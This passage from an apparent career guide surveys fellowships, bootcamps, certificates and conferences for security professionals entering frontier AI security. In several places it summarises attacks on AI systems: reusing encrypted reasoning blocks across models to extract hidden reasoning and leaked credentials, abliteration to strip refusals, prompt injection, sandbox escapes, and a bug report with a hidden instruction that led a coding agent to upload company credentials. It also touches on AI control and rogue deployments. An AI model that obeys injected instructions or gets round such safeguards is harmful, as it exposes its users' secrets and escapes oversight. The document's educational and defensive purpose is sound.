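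MATS's *Alexis Carlier, Zainab Ali Majid* describes a stream on AI for cyber defence at Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates breaches. Fellows use its private data to build realistic tests of how well AI models help defenders. MATS's *Asymmetric Security* lists experience of implementing AI model evaluations as essential, so even an experienced incident responder who has never tested a model would have to learn that first, perhaps by building a small public evaluation from published incident reports. For people who would rather start a company, MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes a stream for founders and lists cybersecurity among the desired kinds of expertise.

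### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) invited people from cybersecurity to apply for its Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The priority areas, which include safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents and serious misuse, are mostly general AI safety research. A project on misuse could be close to work on AI for cyber defence, but the announcement does not mention protecting model weights or data centres.

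Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, remotely or from Constellation's offices in Berkeley, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). They receive credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so, like Anthropic's fellows, they see little of how a developer defends itself.

OpenAI asked for references and said it would weigh research ability, technical judgement and execution above credentials. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. That left them about seven weeks to leave a job before the fellowship started, so an engineer with a three-month notice period would have had to resign before hearing the result or ask for a later start.

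### What fellows have worked on

Yoav Tzfati is the clearest example of someone from a security company working on frontier AI security through a fellowship. According to his biography at the Institute for Security and Technology, he led engineering at CyCognito on a tool that automatically finds which of a client's systems are exposed to attackers. He then worked on supply-chain and machine security with the SL5 group through MATS, with Thiergart as his mentor. MATS lists the resulting standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, among its research outputs and names Tzfati as the fellow.

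The work would be familiar to anyone who has prepared a company for a security audit. The group started from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use, and listed what an SL5 data centre would have to add or change. For physical security, it drew on US government standards for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. It began with requirements that take years to meet, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware, because a developer cannot meet these quickly once an attack seems likely. The first version leaves out many controls that SL5 would need, and the group has asked AI developers and government agencies to help revise it.

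By then, Tzfati had already taken part in MATS on a different subject, methods for testing whether AI systems behave as intended. His case shows that security experience can be useful in a fellowship, but it is weak evidence that a security engineer with no background in AI safety would have won the same place.

A more technical MATS project, by Alexander Panfilov, Joachim Schaeffer and colleagues, involved stealing information from commercial AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hide this text partly so that rivals cannot train on it to copy the model's abilities. The developer's servers send the reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted blocks, and the software returns them with its next request. The researchers noticed that a block from one user's session also worked in another session, and even with another model from the same company.

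The researchers exploited this by passing a block from a strong model to a weaker one with fewer safeguards and getting the weaker model to print the hidden text. The attack worked against models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. MATS reports that in a larger test, on 315,320 blocks that developers had left in public code repositories, the researchers recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords or access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. They reported the flaw to the companies and proposed fixes. Someone who has tested web applications will recognise the mistake, which was to accept a valid token without checking whose it was.

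At Anthropic, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian built AI agents that search for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Anthropic reports that the agents identified vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and found two previously unknown ones. An earlier fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic adopted it in the safeguards for its more dangerous models. The smart-contract project mainly measured what attackers could do with AI, while the jailbreak project protected a deployed model from misuse. Neither involved guarding model weights. It is unclear whether these fellows had held security jobs.

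Fellows can also investigate how hardware leaks information. SPAR, which connects people with AI safety research mentors, offered a project in spring 2026 on what an eavesdropper could learn from the processors that run AI models. Some large models send each piece of text through only a few of their internal components, called experts. An eavesdropper who measured the processors' radio signals, power use or sound might work out which experts were active and then guess the text. Hardware experience would help more on this project than familiarity with AI research.

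### Other fellowships that security people have joined

Gabriel Kulp, who mentored the SPAR project, is a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND, according to the AI Security Forum's list of people in the field. This suggests that RAND fellows can do at least some technical security research. But Kulp ran the project in a personal capacity and RAND did not endorse it, so it does not show what fellows do in their work for RAND.

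ERA, a research fellowship on AI safety and governance, is open to security professionals, but few people in its latest summer cohort had a security background. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* profiles 24 people, most of them from AI research, law, policy or university study. Deeksha Dangwal comes closest to a mid-career security researcher. She designed systems for secure computation during her doctorate and worked on privacy at Meta. During her fellowship, she studied how to detect training that stops a model from refusing requests. Harper Gibbs, an undergraduate who had researched hardware side channels, worked on verifying how computers that run AI models move their working memory between devices.

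Think tanks also offer cybersecurity fellowships with no particular connection to frontier AI. New America's *Announcing the 2025 #ShareTheMicInCyber Fellows* introduces mid-career professionals who chose their own subjects. One was studying how limited digital literacy and unreliable internet access affect people's security online. Fellows spend a year with the think tank and receive an honorarium and help publishing and promoting their work, according to New America's *Fellowship Program Overview*. The fellowship could suit an engineer who wants to move into policy and is willing to propose an AI topic, but it won't provide supervision from someone who protects AI models.

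### Keeping a job or leaving it

An engineer on the Heron fellowship could work 136 to 510 hours over 17 weeks, compared with 680 hours at Anthropic. To see what this means for income, we can return to the invented engineer from the section on grants, who earns $180,000 a year. Suppose Heron pays for three milestones, and an engineer who wants to give it 30 hours a week arranges to work half-time in their usual job.

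| | Heron, 8 hours a week | Heron, 30 hours a week | Anthropic, 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the fellowship | 136 | 510 | 680 |
| Salary from the usual job | $58,800 | $29,400 | $0 |
| Fellowship pay | $3,000 to $6,000 | $3,000 to $6,000 | $65,450 |
| Total before tax | $61,800 to $64,800 | $32,400 to $35,400 | $65,450 |
| Job at the end | Yes | Yes, if the employer restores the hours | No |

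The full-time fellowship pays this engineer slightly more than the old job did. The main drawbacks of leaving are the risk of being out of work afterwards and the loss of pension contributions, bonuses and company shares. With the same tax rate and living costs as before, and if the fellowship's benefits include health insurance, the engineer would finish with about $25,500. That is enough for another three months of living costs and insurance, at the earlier figure of $20,700. People who earn much more than $180,000, or who rely on unvested shares, would do worse.

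MATS pays much less. Its Winter 2027 stipend is roughly $17,300 over twelve weeks, in which time the engineer would earn $41,500 in salary. Free housing and meals narrow the gap, although they save little for someone who still has to pay rent or a mortgage at home. But the Systems Security track's work is closer to frontier AI security than most of Anthropic's published projects.

Someone with a 40-hour job who spends ten hours a week on Heron, a part-time fellowship, will do 170 hours in total, a quarter of what an Anthropic fellow does. That is enough to contribute a working component to a team's prototype, but a project that needs long experiments or repeated failed attempts will probably suffer. Adding thirty hours to a full-time job makes a 70-hour week, which few people could keep up for four months. Engineers who can negotiate shorter hours at work may find the middle option attractive,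 and a small grant could replace some of the lost pay if both programmes allow it.

As with grants, most engineers would do well to start part-time. Going full-time makes more sense for someone who is well matched with a particular mentor.

### What to check before applying

People who keep their jobs during a fellowship need their employer's permission. Heron asks on its form whether applicants can legally work as contractors where they live, but that right does not override an employment contract that forbids outside work. Such contracts may also give the employer ownership of inventions related to its business. A security company could reasonably argue that this clause covers a tool for guarding model weights, even if the engineer wrote it at home on a day off.

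It is safest to get the employer's written consent, naming the project and stating the hours, who will own the code and whether the engineer may publish it. A manager's general approval may not be enough if the fellowship wants to release the result as open source. Engineers should also keep their employer's equipment, data and paid software out of the project. Work on breaking into commercial products requires particular care, because the vendor might be the employer's customer or supplier.

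Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, which rules out many otherwise strong candidates. Fellows must already have the right to work full-time in the United States, the UK or Canada, and must stay in that country during the programme. An engineer in California whose visa depends on their current employer would probably not qualify. The listing is easy to misread because it includes the statement "We do sponsor visas!" in a section on Anthropic's permanent jobs. That policy could still help a fellow from abroad who is later offered a permanent job.

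The Astra Fellowship, a programme of three to six months at Constellation in Berkeley, offers visa support. Its January 2026 round covered AI safety generally, provided about $15,000 a month for computing, and helped fellows find jobs afterwards. MATS has advised fellows to visit the United States as business visitors. In an earlier call, it told applicants that a B-1 visa allowed up to 180 days and the visa waiver programme up to 90. The Winter 2027 MATS fellowship lasts 82 days, which would fit within either limit but leave only eight days for an extension under the waiver. Immigration rules change, so the current limits need checking with MATS or a lawyer before anyone books travel.

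Full-time fellows may not be employees of the organization that runs the fellowship. In its original 2024 call, Anthropic said fellows would not officially be its employees. Applicants for a current cohort should ask who would pay them and under what kind of contract, because this may affect their tax, insurance and right to work.

Fellowships that say "no AI experience required" may still expect applicants to have relevant research or project experience. Anthropic's selection process includes a discussion of research, and several MATS mentors expect a record of leading projects or testing models. Applicants with no published research could publish a short write-up of one experiment, including what went wrong, so they have something to discuss in the interview.

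A research paper may not impress the people who hire security engineers. They advertise mainly for experience of building and defending systems, and a paper about a new attack is weak evidence that its author can run a reliable service. Warr's stream at MATS offers some evidence of what one security engineer values. Warr prefers fellows who are excited about delivering working open-source code as well as papers, and asks them to choose work that will matter within twelve months over work that looks impressive.

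The form of a fellowship's output is worth negotiating at the start. Someone who wants to protect model weights at an AI developer could ask to finish with a prototype that another engineer can install and test, with the paper as its documentation. A paper and a benchmark might suit someone who wants to work at a specialist firm such as Irregular, which measures how well AI models can hack. To decide, fellows can show their project plan to someone who hires for the job they want and ask what would make that person read further.

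## Bootcamps, courses and certificates

A security professional can often attend a bootcamp on annual leave, but such a short course leaves little time to produce work an employer could judge. The AI Security Bootcamp is the clearest example. Its organisers recruited for an edition in London in August 2025 and another in Singapore in April 2026, and only the Singapore edition was for people already working in security.

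### Two editions for opposite audiences

| | London | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4 to 29 August 2025, last week optional | 20 to 26 April 2026 |
| Places | 20 | 10 to 12 |
| What applicants should know | Deep learning and Python | Security, with at least five years of hands-on work |
| What the course adds | Security | AI, and the threats to it |
| Selection | Form, simple coding test, conversation | Form, short work exercise, 30-minute interview |
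| Costs covered | Teaching, accommodation, travel, weekday meals | Teaching and accommodation, with limited help for travel |

*Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025), the organisers' call for the London edition, asked for people who cared about AI safety and had deep learning experience. A security background was optional. The course began with cryptography, Linux security and breaking network protocols, then moved on to AI infrastructure and attacks on models. An experienced security engineer would already have known much of the first half. On a typical day, participants heard a lecture or studied a real exploit, then did programming exercises in pairs. In the optional fourth week, they could build a security tool with a mentor, reproduce a known attack in a controlled setting or try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

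For the Singapore edition, the organisers asked for security professionals and required no AI experience. They gave no reason for switching audiences, but said they chose the subjects because existing training concentrates on attacks on AI applications, such as prompt injection, and neglects the wider threats to frontier systems. Pranav Gade, who created the bootcamp and led the Singapore edition, was a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The security lead, Nitzan Shulman, came from the Heron initiative, which offers the part-time fellowship described earlier.

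AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* describes another free course similar to the London edition. It offers two to six weeks of training for people who want to advance AI safety and may know nothing about security. Each day covers one defence, usually alongside a past breach that it might have prevented. For example, participants study the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, then build a network that checks every access attempt. A working security engineer would learn little from that day, but might learn something from the day on protecting model weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models.

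Security professionals may gain more from teaching these courses than from taking them. The London organisers advertised paid work for full-time instructors and part-time exercise writers, and the AI Security Forum's course uses teaching assistants. An instructor spends several weeks among AI researchers and may be able to show the exercises to an employer afterwards.

### The Singapore curriculum, day by day

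Participants received preparatory work on machine learning. For the course itself, the organisers planned seven days of lectures, demonstrations, guest speakers and exercises in attack and defence. How much of the material was new would depend on a participant's specialism. The comparisons here assume an engineer who has worked on web applications or cloud systems.

Day 1 covered threat modelling, which means working out what attackers want and how they might get it. The engineer would know the method but probably not all the threats, which included tampering with a model during training and models that act against their developers' wishes. Participants were to write a threat model for an AI deployment that they would attack and defend later in the week.

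Day 2 was probably the least familiar to security professionals. It covered adversarial examples, such as a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misidentify it. This weakness comes from what the model has learned, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Other topics were hidden triggers planted in models, watermarks (hidden patterns that identify a model's output) and the extraction of model weights. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of a model from its answers without breaking into a server, and ordinary access controls do little to stop a paying customer from doing this. The sessions on storing weights and training data securely were closer to conventional security work.

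Day 3 covered language models. Prompt injection will remind a web security engineer of SQL injection, where a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but this works less well for a language model, which reads both as one stream of text. Developers therefore add filters for the model's inputs and outputs, and probes that look for warning signs in its internal activity. The day also covered abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Anyone who steals the weights can do this.

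Day 4, on infrastructure, would have been the most familiar to a cloud security engineer. It covered flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use Nvidia processors, and the design of sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted programs). Malware analysts already build sandboxes for programs that try to escape, but an AI agent is harder to contain because it also has to do useful work, which often requires tools and some network access.

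Day 5 returned to model weights, using RAND's report on protecting them. It also covered mathematical checks on a model's output and ways to detect rogue deployments, which are copies of a model running without the developer's authorisation or oversight. Some of that detection is ordinary security work, such as looking for unexplained computing use.

Day 6 covered data centres, including their power, networks, physical protection and staff, with a possible site visit. Most of this would be familiar to someone who has secured a bank's data centre but might be new to a web specialist.

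The final day covered hardware governance and AI control, which means ways of using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The hardware sessions dealt with the AI chip supply chain and how to guard against violations of an international treaty on AI. Few security engineers will have worked on treaties, but many will have had to prove to a suspicious outsider what software a machine is running, which is a similar technical problem.

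Seven days is too short to become competent in all of these topics. The course is better for finding out which one is worth studying for the next six months, perhaps with a small grant or a part-time fellowship. People who cannot attend can use the list of topics as a reading plan, starting with Days 2 and 3. They can also check the bootcamp's website for a further edition. The Singapore bootcamp was scheduled next to two hacker conferences, and a later edition may be too.

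### What a place costs

Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends, lists a June 2025 grant of $223,134 to Conjecture for a four-week AI security bootcamp with twenty participants. This is almost certainly the AI Security Bootcamp, whose London edition began two months later. The grant record doesn't name it, but the length and number of places match, Gade worked at Conjecture, and the London organisers thanked Open Philanthropy, Coefficient's name at the time of the grant, for its support.

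Open Philanthropy also recommended an earlier, separate grant of almost the same size, $223,569, to Conjecture for ARENA, a programme that teaches machine learning to people interested in AI safety.

If the grant for the London bootcamp covered the full cost and every place was filled, each place cost about $11,200, or $558 for each of the twenty weekdays, including accommodation, travel and meals. Some commercial courses charge more per day for teaching alone. Destination Certification's *3-Day AAISM Bootcamp*, an online course in AI security management, costs $1,797, or $599 a day.

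A funder could instead have used the $223,134 for three or four Career Transition Grants of BlueDot's average size. The bootcamp teaches twenty people for a month, while the grants would support three or four people working full-time for longer. Many of the bootcamp's participants will need further support before they can do the work. Some bootcamps cost less. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Cybersecurity Bootcamp* records $42,807 for a course lasting several weeks for students interested in AI safety, but it is hard to compare the cost per place without the number of students.

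For participants, the largest cost may be lost pay. The hypothetical engineer on $180,000 a year would lose about $13,800 by taking four weeks of unpaid leave for a course like London's, more than the grant spent on each place. A week in Singapore would cost $3,500 in pay, or five days of annual leave, plus the flight. The shorter format is therefore much easier for someone mid-career. It is unclear who paid for the Singapore edition or how much it cost.

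### Certificates and courses for the wider industry

Most training sold as "AI security" is about the AI systems that ordinary companies adopt. Two new examples are CompTIA's SecAI+ certificate and ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certificate. CompTIA also issues the widely held Security+ certificate, and ISACA is a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems.

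| | SecAI+ | AAISM |
|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | None, but CompTIA recommends three to four years in IT and at least two in security | An active CISM or CISSP, two established security certificates |
| Exam | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes | 90 questions |
| Securing AI systems | 40% | 38% (technologies and controls) |
| Governance and risk | 19% | 62% |
| Using AI in security work | 24% | Not a separate subject |
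| Basic AI concepts | 17% | Not a separate subject |
| Exam price | $359 | $459 for members, $599 for others |

The information on exam content comes from the issuers' own outlines, CompTIA's *SecAI+* and ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*. CompTIA launched its exam on 17 February 2026, and it includes practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. The prices come from companies that sell training, so they need checking. ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+* gives the SecAI+ price. Training Camp gives the AAISM prices, but it lists a twelve-month limit for sitting the exam after registering, whereas ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* lists six months. ISACA charges a further $50 application fee.

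AAISM is further from frontier AI security than SecAI+. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* presents it as proof that someone can deploy AI systems in a business and manage the risks. The exam questions cover topics such as choosing vendors, writing policies and planning for incidents. SecAI+ is more technical. It covers attacks on models and their data, which also matter to frontier developers, but about a quarter of the exam is on using AI to detect threats and automate security work.

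It is unclear whether any frontier AI employer asks for either certificate. The senior role at Anthropic discussed earlier requires long engineering experience and deep security expertise, and passing a single exam is weak evidence of either. Before paying for a certificate, applicants can check whether their target employers' current job listings mention it.

The certificates make more sense for someone who wants to secure AI at a bank or hospital, especially if their employer pays. Many courses prepare people for the exams, including a five-day online course for SecAI+ launched by CIAT (2026), a college in California and New Mexico, with unlimited attempts at the exam. CompTIA estimates that its main self-study course takes 30 to 60 hours. An engineer who wants to guard model weights would probably gain more by spending those hours on RAND's report and a small public project.

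Live courses at conferences tend to be more practical. DEF CON's *AI SecureOps* was a two-day course in Singapore on attacking and defending companies' AI applications and agents. It cost S$2,850 and sold out, although its first day clashed with the last day of the AI Security Bootcamp. For people who want to do research, the University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety* advertised an eight-week summer bootcamp in 2026 for £3,000, with scholarships available. Paying the fee and taking eight weeks off work is a lot to ask, since several of the fellowships described earlier pay their participants.

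### A state-funded course in Maryland

Governments sometimes pay for this training to help people find better jobs. *AI Security Accelerator Program* describes one such course, which Maryland's labour department funds for 20 members of the non-profit Women in CyberSecurity (WiCyS). Applicants must live or work in Maryland, and can be unemployed, underemployed or looking to advance from their current job (WiCyS, 2026).

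Participants take courses from the SANS Institute, a large security training company, and can earn several of its GIAC certificates. They also get a mentor, careers advice and a place at the organisation's annual conference, where they can meet employers. The course teaches them to use AI tools in security operations, counter attacks on AI systems and comply with regulations. This mainly prepares them for AI security jobs in ordinary companies and for using AI in defence, so it is a less direct route to a job at a frontier developer. It may still suit someone who is out of work and needs a recognised qualification quickly.

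WiCyS plans a 2027 version for 300 members across the United States who have three to ten years in the industry. Applications are planned for 4 to 25 January, but the programme depends on a grant that WiCyS had yet to secure. Maryland also pays for a larger programme, run by SANS itself and designed for at least 60 participants, but SANS has closed applications for its AI group.

### A study of long and short courses

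Organisers have published little evidence on how much people learn from such courses. *Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners*, by Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, compares two versions of a course at Loyola University Chicago. The course's intended audience included data scientists and software engineers as well as security professionals. About half of those who enrolled had formal security training.

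The long version had twelve workshops over six months in 2024, and the short one covered the same subjects in six weekly workshops in early 2025. Each workshop combined an hour of lectures or discussion with an hour of practical exercises. The exercises included attacking models and trying out defences. Workshops were held in the evening so that people could attend after work, and the short version also used recorded lectures.

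| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 26 | 30 |
| Completed | 5 (19%) | 11 (37%) |
| Answered the final survey | 2 | 5 |
| AI security score before | Not reported | 20% on average, from 19 people |
| AI security score after | Not reported separately | 56% on average, from 5 people |

The abstract gives 78 participants, but the two enrolment figures add up to 56. Nazari and colleagues conclude that the short version had better completion rates and similar learning outcomes. Better completion is plausible, since a six-week commitment is easier to keep, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The finding of similar learning outcomes has almost no support, because it is based on two people from one course and five from the other.

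The rise from 20% to 56% is also hard to interpret. Nineteen people took the first test but only five took the second, and those five may have known more to begin with. Two of them scored 12 and 14 out of 15, while the other three scored 3, 6 and 7, all less than half. There was no comparison group of similar people who had studied on their own.

Course designers can learn more from the practical problems. Some participants couldn't unzip a file, while others had years of experience with AI. Two of the five people who answered the final survey gave the practical assignments the lowest possible rating for clarity, and one complained about having to pay for enough computing to do them. The Singapore bootcamp's selection exercise and preparatory work should reduce the differences in skill, but an engineer may still want to ask the organizers of any course what participants need to know on the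 first day.

Even a reliable gain in knowledge may not lead to a new job. Nazari and colleagues did not measure job outcomes, but they suggest studying the effect on careers in future. Certificates and bootcamp places are also limited evidence, since they show only that someone passed an exam or was selected by the organisers. Participants who want more to show an employer could turn an exercise into public work, for example by expanding a first-day threat model into an analysis of a real open-source AI system.

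## Events at and around hacker conferences

Conferences are a good place for engineers to show a tool or threat model to someone who hires. Black Hat, a commercial security conference, and DEF CON, a hacker convention, both take place in Las Vegas in the same week each August. Hanselman (2026), in *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences*, gives a reported attendance of more than 23,000 for Black Hat in 2026 and describes DEF CON as about the same size.

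The AI Security Forum, the event most focused on frontier AI security, is much smaller, and its organisers choose who attends. Most events that sell tickets to anyone cover ordinary companies' AI applications or the use of AI in security work.

| Event | Edition | Way in | Price | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Forum, Las Vegas | August 2025 | Application | None advertised | Frontier AI security |
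| AI Village at DEF CON | August 2026 | DEF CON badge | $520 for the badge | Security of AI agents and applications |
| AI Summit at Black Hat | August 2026 | Ticket | $2,499 | AI in company security |
| Real World AI Security, Stanford | June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Research on attacks and defences |
| [un]prompted, San Francisco | March and October 2026 | Ticket | $175 | Security of AI applications, AI in security work |

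### The AI Security Forum

The forum grew out of a community of security professionals in the effective altruism movement. It was first held on 10 August 2023, as a half-day event called the Existential InfoSec Forum. Wim van der Schoot organised it with support from EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism's events staff. The plan included talks, small workshops, a dinner and a session on building a career in information security.

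In 2024 the event expanded to a full day and took its present name, with about 180 people expected (AI Security Forum, 2024). It has since also run in other cities.

| Place | Date | People | Groups that ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 8 August 2024 | About 180 | AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Palisade Research |
| Paris | 9 February 2025 | About 200 | AI Risk Mitigation Fund, FAR.AI |
| Washington | 2025 | About 150 | Not stated |
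| Las Vegas | 7 August 2025 | About 200 | AI Risk Mitigation Fund, ERA |
| Tel Aviv | 10 December 2025 | About 200 | AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Heron |
| Washington | 18 June 2026 | Announced only | Not stated |

The Washington edition of the AI Security Forum suits people who want to work in or near government. According to the forum, the 2025 event drew staff from AI developers and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and State, and members of Congress spoke. It had three workshops, on model weights, AI hardware, and cooperation between companies and government.

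*Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a broader programme in Paris, with talks on nuclear strategy, biological models and tricking robot dogs into covert surveillance. Jacob Lagerros of Ulyssean spoke on a topic closer to protecting models: how an AI on a computer with no network connection might still leak data by varying the computer's power use in a pattern that someone outside could read. FAR.AI put the recordings on YouTube, so a newcomer can get much of the technical content without travelling.

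An engineer at the AI Security Forum in Tel Aviv could have met people behind several of the programmes described earlier. The listed speakers included Abbey Chaver, who works on grants at Coefficient Giving, Ezra Hausdorff, who directs the Heron initiative, and Omer Nevo, the technical head of Irregular. Two investors also spoke. This mix would have been useful to someone unsure whether to ask for a grant, join a fellowship or start a company.

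There is no public sign that a Las Vegas edition ran in August 2026. The organisers may have skipped it or held it privately. Anyone planning a trip around the forum should check with them before booking.

### Who runs the forum and who gets in

Caleb Parikh has co-organised every edition from August 2024 onwards, with different colleagues each time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grantmaker, co-ran four of them. Hack Club, an American non-profit, is the forum's fiscal sponsor, which means it gives the forum a legal home and can receive donations for it, but does not necessarily fund the forum itself.

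CoSAI, an industry coalition on secure AI, co-sponsored the 2025 dinner in Las Vegas, and the investment firm Halcyon Ventures did the same in Tel Aviv. The forum also asks for donations on its website. Its event pages don't list a budget, so a funder would have to ask how much the events cost per attendee and who would attend without the subsidy.

People apply to attend the Las Vegas event and fill in a form to register interest in the Washington one. The organisers turn some people away because space is limited. In 2024 they told applicants that applying early would improve their chances, and they asked readers who could not come to recommend others, which gives an advantage to engineers who already know someone in the field.

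The deadline that year was 20 July, less than three weeks before the event. Flights and hotels for DEF CON week are easier to book well before the deadline, so applicants may have to pay for travel before they know the result, which makes a refundable hotel room worth a small premium.

### A day at the forum

The AI Security Forum's published programme for Las Vegas in 2025 ran from breakfast at 9 a.m. to the end of dinner at 11 p.m. Sella Nevo of RAND opened the main talks with a review of the field's progress over the past year. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, spoke next about how the company reached ASL-3, its own protection standard for more capable models. A manager from the American defence research agency DARPA spoke about a contest to build AI systems that repair critical software.

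After lunch the programme split into four tracks with nineteen sessions in total: six on securing AI infrastructure, six on AI for defence, five on offensive security and testing, and two on hardware that can prove what a computer is doing. Across the tracks, roughly ten sessions were about protecting frontier models or the systems that run them, a much larger share than at any of the open events. Most of the others were about AI's ability to attack or defend ordinary software.

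The workshops required more participation than the talks. In one, attendees brought laptops with Docker (software that runs programs in isolated containers) and built a test of an AI agent's hacking skills, using tools from the UK's AI Security Institute. In another, they learned to build agents that carry out attacks. Van der Schoot, by then a security engineer at Anthropic, ran a tabletop exercise simulating the coming years, in which players made decisions for AI companies, governments and hostile states.

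Buck Shlegeris led an hour-long session on AI agents that do AI research. Such agents may need access to model weights, research secrets and huge amounts of computing power, which a developer would hesitate to give an unvetted new employee. The group discussed which of the resulting threats are hard to stop with ordinary security methods. Someone who had run an insider-threat programme at a bank could have contributed a lot to this discussion.

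At three o'clock, van der Schoot's exercise clashed with a talk about founding companies to protect model weights, given in conversation with Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's report on the subject. A career changer would probably have gained more from the exercise, because solving a problem with an Anthropic engineer for an hour is better than listening to someone on a stage. The engineer could also have seen how the newcomer thinks.

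Breakfast, lunch, three breaks and dinner took up 7.75 of the day's 14 hours. These periods had no formal sessions, but attendees could look at demonstrations during the breaks and at a one-hour demo fair during dinner. Anyone who left after the closing panel at 7:15 p.m. missed the longest stretch of free conversation.

### DEF CON's AI Village

The AI Village, a volunteer group, has run its own area at DEF CON since 2018, and anyone with a conference badge can enter. In August 2023 it hosted a public red-teaming exercise (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), where attendees tried to make language models from several companies misbehave. The exercise tested what people could get the models to say, which is a different problem from protecting model weights from theft.

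By August 2026 the focus had moved to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The AI Village programme had 34 posters, 12 sessions on DEF CON's stages, six fireside chats and two competitions. Some posters described how to attack agents through phone calls, Slack messages and product descriptions, and how to spread harmful instructions from one agent to the next. Others covered detection, including a study of how carefully people check what an agent did before they approve it.

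Little of this was about guarding frontier models. The most relevant poster, by Colin Shea-Blymyer and Kyle Miller, examined a Chinese distillation campaign. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can copy some of the second model's abilities without stealing its weights. Simcha Kosman also gave a talk on breaking out of the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code, a flaw in a frontier company's systems.

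The village is still a reasonable place to meet staff from frontier developers. Its main panel, described in AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* (2026), had Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy head of security, and Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google. They were to discuss how to release models that help both attackers and defenders. A panel on the main stage is a poor setting for a job conversation, but the fireside chats were in the village's own room, and the organisers encouraged people to interrupt.

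The posters were new in 2026 and may be the best option for a first-time presenter. Two or three ran each hour on Friday and Saturday, with their authors there to answer questions. An engineer who doesn't want to give a talk can spend an hour explaining one piece of work to anyone who stops.

In the HalCTF competition, individuals or teams of up to five build an agent that attacks the targets for them. The organisers supply all of the model computing, so a team cannot win by owning more processors. Competitors can also show the finished agent to employers, though it mainly measures how well AI models can hack.

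### Black Hat and its AI Summit

About 29% of the briefings at Black Hat USA 2026 (35 of 121) were on AI, according to a count by Rousseau (2026) a week before the event. This count needs some caution because Rousseau was writing for Straiker, an AI security company that benefits if the subject seems important, and included any talk on using language models to find flaws. tl;dr sec (2024) found more than 60 AI talks at that year's Black Hat, DEF CON and the smaller BSidesLV combined. The two counts cover different events, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

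Of the briefings Rousseau describes individually, ten are about attacks on AI agents, nine are about using language models to find or exploit flaws in other software, six are about defences, and two are about attacks on the infrastructure that runs AI. None is about protecting model weights from theft. Black Hat is therefore mostly a conference on application security and the use of AI for cyber defence or attack.

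Some of the defensive work would transfer well to AI developers. Engineers from Roblox, the games company, were due to explain how they contained Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after an instruction hidden in a bug report led it to upload company credentials to a public site. They separated the agent from the credentials, restricted its network access and monitored its behaviour. AI developers face a harder version of this task with agents inside their own networks. An engineer who has done this work at an ordinary company may already have enough material for a good talk without first taking a fellowship.

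Black Hat's AI Summit is a separate one-day event before the briefings. A pass cost $2,499 in 2026 and included lunch, a drinks reception and three days' entry to the exhibition hall. The organisers promised advice on using AI in security, protecting a company's AI systems and following regulations. The sponsors were mainly security vendors. An engineer interested in model weights would learn very little about them there.

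Black Hat (2026) scheduled five other summits for the same day. It advertised panels with executives from Anthropic, CVS Health and TD Bank across the six summits. Anyone hoping to meet a speaker from Anthropic would have needed to check which summit included that speaker before buying a pass.

### Conferences for practitioners and researchers

Two AI security conferences started in 2026. This newer kind of event is cheaper than older conferences, at least where the organisers publish a price, and has a smaller trade fair.

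The first [un]prompted conference took place in San Francisco on 3 and 4 March. An attendee, wkandek (2026), puts the audience at more than 700 in person and 1,500 online, and says more people wanted places than the organisers could take. Conference Intel's *[un]prompted 2026* lists 55 talks on two stages. In the opening talk, Gadi Evron argued that most security conferences are bad at creating the informal connections between peers that matter most.

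The talks leaned towards companies' own use of AI. Snyder (2026), in *[un]prompted*, saw a shift from theoretical worries to methods people had tried, and described how the field had grown from stopping employees leaking data to securing every AI system in an organisation. Other talks covered using AI to find vulnerabilities, including one in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic showed how he had used Claude Code to find flaws in the Linux kernel.

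The October call for speakers, [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2026), invited more frontier work, including talks on detecting deception inside a model, extracting models, enforcing rules through AI chips and tracking who runs very large computing clusters. But these were a few items in long lists, and most of the five tracks were about building, attacking or running AI systems in ordinary production.

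Stanford's conference is more academic. Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* describes a meeting on 23–25 June where university researchers and industry practitioners cover attacks and defences from a model's training to its use. These topics could include both frontier and application security. The lab takes nominations for speakers at the next conference, which may give a fellow with a new paper a chance to speak.

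### From an event to a job

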